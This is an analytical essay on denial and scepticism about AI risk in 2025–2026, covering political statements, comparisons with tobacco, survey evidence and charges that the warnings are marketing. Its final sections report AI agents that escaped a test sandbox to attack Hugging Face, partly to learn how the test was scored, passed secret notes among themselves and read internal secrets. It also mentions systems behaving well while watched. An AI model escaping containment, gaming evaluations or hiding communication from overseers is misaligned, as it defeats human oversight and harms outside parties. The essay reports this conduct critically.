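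He considers it close to undeniable that somebody could build a dangerous AI on purpose. That refutes the claim that AI can never do harm, but it does not establish how much harm such a system could do, or whether AI might escape human control without anyone intending it. Those are the points on which most informed sceptics disagree with him.

Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, because they do not exist and nobody can test them, so it is reasonable to call doubts about them scepticism. He reserves the word "denier" for people who see no risk even in existing systems. Many of the people whom others now call deniers do not fit that definition.

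### Baum's conditions in 2025 and 2026

The profits have arrived. In the essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Bregman reports that the AI company Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. Regulation also threatens these profits. According to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026), AI-related shares fell around the world in September 2026 after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

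There are also plenty of sceptics, but many would make poor allies for an AI company. The linguist Noam Chomsky called ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", and the researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for such systems. People who say this mostly think the companies are overselling a flawed product, and often want regulation for other reasons. Cigarette companies needed scientists to say that cigarettes might be safe, and would have had little use for scientists who said that the product did not work.

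It is no longer reasonable to doubt that AI can do difficult intellectual work. It is still uncertain how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and people with the same information give very different estimates.

AI companies and investors are also spending heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for American elections. The fund argued mainly that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China. A voter can accept that argument without doubting that AI is dangerous, so the fund can make it without spreading disinformation about the danger. Unlike the cigarette companies, which kept up a united front for decades, the AI companies are divided. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

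Public dismissals have become much harsher than the ones Baum described, and this time nobody has apologised. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu (2026) reported for Axios, in *I am the Hoax Buster*, that as warnings spread in September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers want, has called the risks overblown.

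By Baum's definition, doubt about AI danger is now heavily politicised. It is less clear that anyone is manufacturing doubt as the tobacco industry did. Sacks and Huang speak openly and have well-known interests, and it is impossible to tell from their public statements whether they privately believe something else.

### Trump's statements and his government's actions

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, citing a summer in which AI agents had hacked another company.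 Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported him. Trump also telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and assured the audience that the robots would not take over.

His denial was not entirely consistent even that day, because he also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. That implies an AI company can do something bad enough for a president to stop.

His government then did several things that seem odd if the danger is a hoax. In late September, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated purpose, according to Associated Press' *Trump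 Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026), was to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Its reported charter is more cautious. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a report due within 120 days on risks to energy, water, finance and biosecurity, and on the possible harm from excessive regulation. The task force may also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches.

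In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", a shift reported in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He added that he did not want them to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether he thought the risk was not real, Trump answered that it was "not nearly as real" as people say, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026).

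In Stanley Cohen's terms, Trump had moved in eight weeks from literal denial to interpretive denial, since a risk that someone can manage must exist. The accord and the task force came within three weeks of the "hoax" posts, before his tone softened. If disbelief weakens effort, the effort should have been greatest when disbelief was weakest.

One explanation is that other people's beliefs mattered more than the president's. AFP reports that voters were pressing lawmakers to curb AI, and a president can respond to that pressure without sharing the voters' fear. Another explanation is that much of the effort was aimed at a different threat. Clayton's comment to the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" was a warning about China.

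The measures were also weak, because companies can abandon a voluntary accord and a task force's report does not restrain anybody. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Stated disbelief may therefore have reduced the effort after all, by limiting it to measures without legal force.

Trump opposed AI regulation long before he called the danger a hoax. After returning to office in 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as Lautier notes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. His disbelief may be a result of the policy rather than its cause, because someone who already dislikes a countermeasure has a reason to doubt the threat. It is hard to tell which it is from one politician over a few months.

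His statements are also very poor evidence about AI itself. Trump has used "hoax" for the Russia investigation, both his impeachments, climate change and concern about the cost of living, so he would probably have used it here whether or not the danger was real. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. Those investments give him a motive to deny the danger, real or imaginary.

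### The comparison with tobacco and climate change

Bregman makes the climate comparison most forcefully, and directs it at his own political side. "Twenty years ago, climate denial was a problem of the right," he writes. "Today, AI denial is a problem of the left." He says AI sceptics have retreated from one claim to the next, as climate deniers did, saying in turn that AI only imitates, that it will never reason, that no serious business uses it, and that it is a financial bubble.

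In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) complains that a surprisingly large number of progressive critics dismissed the summer's hacking incidents as marketing. When a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned of human extinction, some of them called that a publicity stunt too. Futrelle asks how a departing employee who attacks the company could be advertising it. Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide* compares the president's claim that the danger from AI is a "hoax" to decades of ignored climate warnings. Trump also groups AI with climate change, but he thinks both dangers are invented.

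Bregman's sceptics mostly deny that AI is capable, whereas Trump thinks it is tremendously capable, and more important economically than oil and gold, but denies that it is dangerous. Both views can weaken the case for safeguards, since AI that is useless will not take over the world. But most of Bregman's evidence shows that AI can do a great deal, which refutes only the claim that it is not capable.

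That evidence is strong. Bregman cites measurements by the research group METR of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete, timed by how long a skilled person would need. The limit rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. He says that capabilities are doubling every three months, but going from 30 seconds to 12 hours takes about ten and a half doublings, or roughly one every four to five months. That is still extraordinarily fast, and people who said in 2023 that AI could only imitate have been proved wrong.

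AI agents have also broken into other companies' computers, which is solid evidence that existing systems can cause harm their developers did not intend. Anyone who still says that AI cannot do this is denying well-documented events.

The evidence that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control leaves much more room for honest disagreement than the tobacco evidence did. By the late 1950s, researchers could compare thousands of smokers and non-smokers and count the deaths, but nobody can compare worlds with and without superintelligence. People who expect a catastrophe reason from how current systems behave, how fast they are improving and how hard it may be to control something cleverer than its makers. Their reasoning may be sound, and Baum warned that waiting for proof could mean waiting until it was too late.

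The Substack writer onepercentrule, in *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, makes the related objection that tobacco companies "sold doubt after enough was already known", whereas people are arguing about AI while engineers are still building and changing it. The same field, and often the same company, also produces both the technology and the warnings about it, so the scientists and the companies are not on opposite sides.

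The largest difference from tobacco is that people at the leading AI companies make alarming statements in public as well as in private, which leaves less for a whistleblower to reveal. The best evidence against the cigarette companies was that their executives and chemists privately accepted what the companies publicly denied. Coxon said that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put his own estimate at more than 10% within ten years. In July, thousands of people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that urged the US government to get involved in regulating AI.

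AI companies' words and actions may still differ. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" despite what their staff believe. This resembles Cohen's implicatory denial, in which people accept the facts but not what would normally follow from them. Yampolskiy's definition also covers people who accept the risk but fail to act on it, so the companies that warn about it most could count as deniers. Their usual defence, which may be correct but also serves their interests, is that less careful rivals would continue if they stopped.

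The retreat that Bregman describes gives only limited grounds for suspicion, because his list combines claims by different people. Someone who says that AI shares are overpriced may not have said anything about danger. As with the oil executives, the retreat would be more suspicious if the same people kept giving new reasons for the same advice. Some of them may well have done so, and comparing what each person said over the years would show whether they did.

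### Whether "denier" prejudges the question

In ordinary use, "denier" implies that the threat is real, and it also reminds many people of Holocaust denial. Bregman and Futrelle use the word for people who reject documented facts about what AI systems have done, which is fair, if unfriendly. But applying it to someone who has followed the evidence and thinks extinction is unlikely assumes the point in dispute.

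It also groups together positions with very different consequences. Suppose the farmer's barn is worth a million pounds instead of a thousand, and each pound spent on precautions still removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. A farmer who puts the chance of fire at 10% should spend 92.1 pounds, one who puts it at 1% should spend 69.1, and one who puts it at 0.1% should still spend 46.1, while a farmer who thinks fire is a hoax spends nothing.

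If AI could do harm on anything like the scale that Hubinger fears, a sceptic who puts the chance at 1% should therefore want most of the precautions that he does. Someone who calls both that sceptic and Trump deniers has put a likely supporter of safeguards in the same group as their most powerful opponent. (The usual caution about tiny probabilities of huge losses still applies.)

### The sceptics' case

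Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, gave one of the better reasons for doubt in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He argues that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, and that the disaster does not happen if any one of them fails. A disaster might require AI to become far more capable than people, acquire harmful aims, hide them, escape its developers' control and defeat every attempt to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the disaster has about a 3% chance, so a scenario can be improbable even when every step sounds convincing.

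The usual reply is that there are many routes to disaster, and only one has to work. Ten independent routes with about a 3% chance each would give a total of about 27%. But the routes are not independent, because most of them need some of the same steps, such as AI that is far more capable than people. If that step doesn't happen, all of those routes fail. The probabilities for each step are also guesses. If each step had an 80% chance instead of 50%, a single route would have a 33% chance. People who seem to disagree about whether the danger is real may differ only modestly in their estimates for each step.

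Early AI researchers also made grand predictions that failed, which gave sceptics good reason to be wary of later ones. This reason has become much weaker since 2023, because the people proved wrong recently have mostly been those who expected too little of AI. Several of the objections Yampolskiy lists now look weak, including the claims that AI cannot come up with new plans and that it cannot hurt anyone because it has no body. Others have held up better, such as the claims that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic or that something else is more important.

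The claim that the danger from advanced AI is fictitious has serious defenders. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, thinks that the problems AI causes are widespread and multiplying, but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. Neither says that AI is harmless. They doubt one threat partly because they want more attention for others, a motive quite unlike that of the cigarette companies.

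Some people doubt the countermeasures rather than the danger. Bregman, who is very worried about AI, opposes a moratorium because he thinks that data centres banned in California would move to Texas, and those banned in Texas would move to Abu Dhabi. Trump makes a similar argument about China. In the farmer's terms, both claim that *k* is low for that precaution, which a person can believe whatever their estimate of the risk.

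People who are sure that the danger is real still need somebody to check their arguments, because a friendly reader might not have questioned Bregman's doubling rate. Sceptics' arguments need checking just as much. Many sceptics repeated a report that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects brought no measurable return. Bregman, citing the podcaster Rob Wiblin, explains that the 95% included the 80% of companies that had never run a pilot. Of the 20% that had run one, about a quarter succeeded, or 5% of all the companies.

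If doubters expect insults, some will keep quiet, and agreement will be weaker evidence, as it was when Jean Bodin suggested that a critic of witch trials was a witch. Trump's critics have insulted doubters and his allies have insulted believers, so some people on both sides are probably keeping quiet by now. The writer onepercentrule suggests judging doubt by its purpose, and distinguishes corrupted doubt, which is meant to delay oversight, from useful doubt, which helps to establish who is responsible for what. A sceptic who asks which test would show that a model is unsafe, and who must act if the model fails it, helps to build a countermeasure.

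### Whether belief changes support for regulation

If disbelief in a threat weakens the effort to stop it, people who think the danger from AI is fictitious will support less regulation. This seems very likely, but surveys cannot establish it merely by finding that the same people hold both opinions. Someone who dislikes regulation may doubt the danger for that reason, as Trump perhaps did, and someone who dislikes technology companies may believe every warning about them.

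Experiments can at least show whether messages change beliefs. In "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

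This weakens a common argument for playing down the risk of extinction, that discussing it distracts from present problems. It is also encouraging for people who want to warn the public, since many warnings about disease have barely changed people's beliefs. But Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern worry, which may change without much change in what people do. The headlines also warned of a catastrophe rather than denying one, so the results do not show how much calling the danger a "hoax" reduces support for safeguards.

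The effect on policy could be small, because many people want limits on AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In an August 2026 survey by Heatmap, cited by The New Republic, 75% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Probably few of them were thinking of superintelligence, so most might still object even if a president convinced them all that AI would not take over.

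## Claims that warnings about AI are the deception

Some critics say the warnings about AI are themselves the deception, because AI companies gain when people believe that their products could end the world. The alleged strategy is to spread belief in a threat rather than disbelief, as Iraqi exiles did when they passed on false stories about weapons. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the American blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorts the charge into three versions: that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, that they distract from present harms by pointing to distant ones, and that they justify rules that shut out rivals. Alexander thinks all three are clearly false.

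### How AI companies might gain

The communication professor Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar stock market listings. Investors who pay that much expect the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could wipe out civilisation would seem able to handle office tasks such as email. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", but he does not accuse anyone of lying. In his view, a warning can be both true and good advertising.

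In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives distract from present harm by talking about enormous future harm. He wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, and contrasts the executives with cigarette companies, which asked for more evidence of present harm. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating a warning about extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this at a secret meeting, and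 thinks they kept telling the story because they saw that it worked.

Von der Leyen was repeating a warning from the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Kayser-Bril attributes it to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but many academics also signed it.

Philip Ball complains in Prospect mainly about whose views get heard. He says interviewers react with awe when someone from the industry gives a probability of extinction, and rarely ask where the number came from. Ball thinks enthusiasts and alarmists differ less than they seem, since both proclaim AI's "awesome power". He quotes Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who fears that regulation built around a "future fantasy" will miss where the real power lies.

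In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that by warning about their own products, executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires a great deal of capital and leaves the decisions to them. This is close to the third version of the charge, which Alexander says is the most popular. In that version, warnings about AI's dangers could lead a government to trust only a few large, well-connected companies with it and ban everybody else. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry bends the rules to its own benefit.

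The versions do not fit together well. An executive who wants to distract politicians is trying to avoid laws, but shutting out rivals requires a strict one. O'Sullivan's guardians want "minimal regulation", which would let competitors in. A company could want light rules for the products it already sells and expensive licences for newcomers, but then there should be evidence that it lobbies for both.

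### Concern outside the companies

Alexander first replies that experts with no ties to the big AI companies are as worried as the people who work there. His main evidence is a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Katja Grace has led this survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The latest round took place in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from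 5% a year earlier. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more.

A 10% response rate is low, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Fifty-one per cent of 1,489 is about 760 people, or less than 4% of those invited. The survey therefore shows that hundreds of AI researchers think the risk is that high, but not that most do.

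The estimates are also uncertain. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098, although the two questions sound similar. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

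The survey does not fully support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned". The surveyors think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The survey is therefore better evidence of what outsiders think than of how they compare with insiders. The insiders who speak publicly are not a fair sample either. The nonprofit Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, put it at about half. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many came from safety teams.

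Alexander's argument does not require equal concern, however. If companies had invented the danger to sell products, it would be strange for hundreds of academics to believe in it. Academics could have picked up the idea from the companies, which would fit the doubling of the median in one year, but researchers surveyed in 2016 already gave a median of 5%, six years before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product.

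*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have persuaded the others, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but most saw the main dangers in how people use AI, which partly supports Ball and Stilgoe.

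Alexander also cites individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for their work on deep learning and both campaign about the danger. Alexander says that neither had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's examples, left OpenAI in 2021 but now sits on its board, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR, a group that evaluates AI companies' models. Because these people move in such a small world, their warnings may not be fully independent judgements, as with the inspectors who all read the dam owner's figures.

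### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second reply is that the company leaders who now warn about AI did so before they had anything to sell. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who did not then work in technology, joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence. By 2017 he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, and said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped competing organisations could cooperate on it. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

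This is good evidence that Amodei did not make up the danger to promote Anthropic, which he co-founded years later. It is weaker evidence about other executives, and Hedley's story suggests that at least one colleague had different priorities. It also doesn't answer Serazio's charge, because a sincere belief can still make good advertising. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are probably more likely than others to start AI companies, so the belief and the financial interest will often occur together even if neither caused the other.

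Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If the warnings were a sales campaign, one would expect more alarm in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but his account favours the people giving the warnings. The same kind of comparison between private and public statements exposed the cigarette companies.

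### Whether the plots would pay

The third reply, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign that the AI companies' strategy of advertising the risk is new, but it may also mean that frightening the public is usually bad for business. AI-related shares fell after company heads called for slower development, which also suggests that investors did not take these calls as a sales pitch.

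Still, people can adopt foolish plans. Investors may also be more attracted by the claim that AI is very powerful than deterred by the claim that it is very dangerous, especially if they expect the government to do little.

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to check, because lobbying leaves records. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks that applied to the largest AI models, and companies were among its opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. This is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plan to win strict rules by spreading fear. A single company could still support a rule that suits it, and the AI companies are divided on regulation. The best evidence of capture would be a company that lobbied for licences its rivals could not afford while its own staff privately thought the danger was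 small. Kayser-Bril and O'Sullivan instead infer the strategy mostly from who gained. The same method would have led an investigator to blame the Mafia for J. Edgar Hoover's disbelief, because the Mafia benefited from it.

### Whether distant danger crowds out present harm

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction charge in their headline experiments, without needing to know anyone's motives. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly gave each participant five headlines of one kind, or none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content rather than tone.

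In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when it should have fallen if attention to one danger came at the expense of the other. The third experiment gave similar but weaker results.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many comparisons, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

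The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. Kayser-Bril's charge is about politicians, who have limited time. A participant can be concerned about several risks at once, but a legislator who spends a month on rules for superintelligence cannot spend that month on deepfakes.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. For each effect that critics attribute to this talk, including more investment in AI and laws that concentrate on future systems, they ask whether it has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. As for laws,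 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same year that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. They find the distraction argument largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible.

The authors are not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a moratorium. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI as proof that politicians still cared about bias and fraud, while O'Sullivan objects that its most forceful obligations applied to the largest models. Both descriptions are fair and differ mainly in emphasis. But obligations on the largest models fall on the same companies that are accused of talking about extinction to escape regulation.

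### Measures that could add to the harm

The original argument assumes that more effort against a real threat reduces harm. Two groups of writers dispute this without accusing anyone of deception.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so and stayed under human control. They expect the same of AI, because companies and hospitals change slowly however fast the models improve. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm.

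They mainly object to *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on models that anyone can download. A few companies would then control the technology. A flaw in one model could affect everyone at once, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. Only those companies' employees could study the most powerful systems closely, and people who defend computer networks might lose tools they need. A town might similarly keep saboteurs out by giving one engineer the only key to its dam's floodgates, but it could flood if the engineer is away during a storm.

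This strengthens the charge of regulatory capture, because such rules could concentrate power even if the companies that asked for them were sincere. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks. They admit that making AI widely available would help if AI is a normal technology but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it is not. They therefore prioritize measures that help in either case, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

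An incident in July 2026 weakened their argument that the risks come mainly from putting AI to use rather than from developing it. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had put those agents to use yet. A licence would not obviously have prevented the attack, though, because OpenAI would surely have had one.

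The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that people should not take measures to make AI safer. They compare the situation to that of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk, she will climb higher before falling and will die instead of breaking a few bones. Their argument about AI has the same four premises: a serious failure will happen, it will be worse the more powerful AI is at the time, safety measures postpone it until AI is more powerful, and people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

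Suppose that without a safety measure, the first serious failure would come in the second year and kill 10,000 people, and that the death toll of such a failure doubles with each year that passes. A measure that delays the failure until the sixth year would raise the toll to 160,000. If the measure might also prevent the failure altogether, it would need about a 94% chance of doing so to bring the expected toll back down to 10,000.

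Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. They also argue that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, chance would eventually give the danger a temporary lead.

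The argument's weaker point is its focus on the first failure. A climber who falls from four feet may give up climbing, but AI developers may start again. If they do, going without the measure leads to 10,000 deaths in the second year and another 160,000 in the sixth, which is worse than the delay. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. They agree that it is right to save the village, even though the first attack will then be larger. They answer that an AI catastrophe is not certain, as the terrorist's attacks are, and that an early disaster might help to prevent a later one. It might do so if it were frightening enough. The attack on Hugging Face led to calls for a slowdown but did not stop development, though it killed nobody and so was far smaller than anything they would count as a failure.

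The argument also offers AI companies no reassurance. It counts against safety measures that let AI development continue, not against stopping or reversing it, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence. Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose most such bans. Both arguments imply that efforts against a threat can backfire, but they differ on which efforts do.

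### Opposite motives in one industry

Technology companies have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to deny it, and sometimes they do both. Kayser-Bril, who accuses the industry of exaggerating danger, reports that in a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Cigarette companies used the same method. The distraction argument has also had a defender inside an AI company: Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions.

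Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he is not worried about extinction, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a financial interest in AI discredits Amodei's warnings, it also discredits LeCun's reassurances. Under Seth Baum's distinction, either view could be politicised and still be correct. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

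Likelihood ratios show how much to discount a warning from a company that profits from alarm. Suppose such a company had an 80% chance of issuing a warning if the danger were large and a 70% chance if it were small. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a large danger should raise that estimate only to about 11% on hearing the warning. A reassurance from a company that profits from calm is equally weak evidence.

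A warning is more credible when the speaker risks money to give it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, and Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Their sacrifices are strong evidence that they believe what they say. But people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false, and whether these warnings are right depends on the AI systems.

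## Concealed evidence of danger in AI companies and AI systems

The companies that build AI systems hold most of the evidence about what those systems might do. Anyone can try a released chatbot, but some of the most alarming behaviour of 2026 took place in internal tests, and only the companies had the full records. A company that could lose customers or face a lawsuit has a reason to keep such records private. A newer worry is that the systems might hide evidence by behaving well while people are watching.

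### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In the second week of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was and had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

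The five days do not show that OpenAI was hiding anything. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. A Reuters investigation listed in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* (2026) cited sources who said the company had not noticed for a week. Both accounts could be true if the team found the activity late. A company that does not know what its agents are doing is not concealing it, but the public is no better informed than if it were.

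The rest came out in stages, mostly from OpenAI. On 28 July it added that its models had got into accounts on four other services. On 5 August two of its staff told a security conference that the trouble went back to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). In a technical report later that month, OpenAI described an outage that its agents had caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI. OpenAI had not mentioned those secrets in July, perhaps because it was still investigating.

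In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports another admission, concerning an Australian government website. Hugging Face, an outsider, revealed the best-known incident, and the companies revealed most of the others. The companies deserve credit for that, but they spoke only after Hugging Face had made the subject public, and nobody can tell whether they would have done so otherwise. Outsiders can also discover only what reaches them. Hugging Face noticed the agents because they were on its servers, but it could not have noticed the messages that agents were passing inside OpenAI in May.

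In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If that number is correct, there were far more incidents than the public has heard about.

A company can also disclose an incident but dispute what it means. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin. According to the list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. Its explanation was close to what Stanley Cohen calls interpretive denial. It may be partly right, because an agent in a badly configured test could mistake a real computer for part of the exercise. But if an agent knew the computer was real and attacked it anyway, the misconfiguration only gave it the opportunity.

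### Employees who speak out

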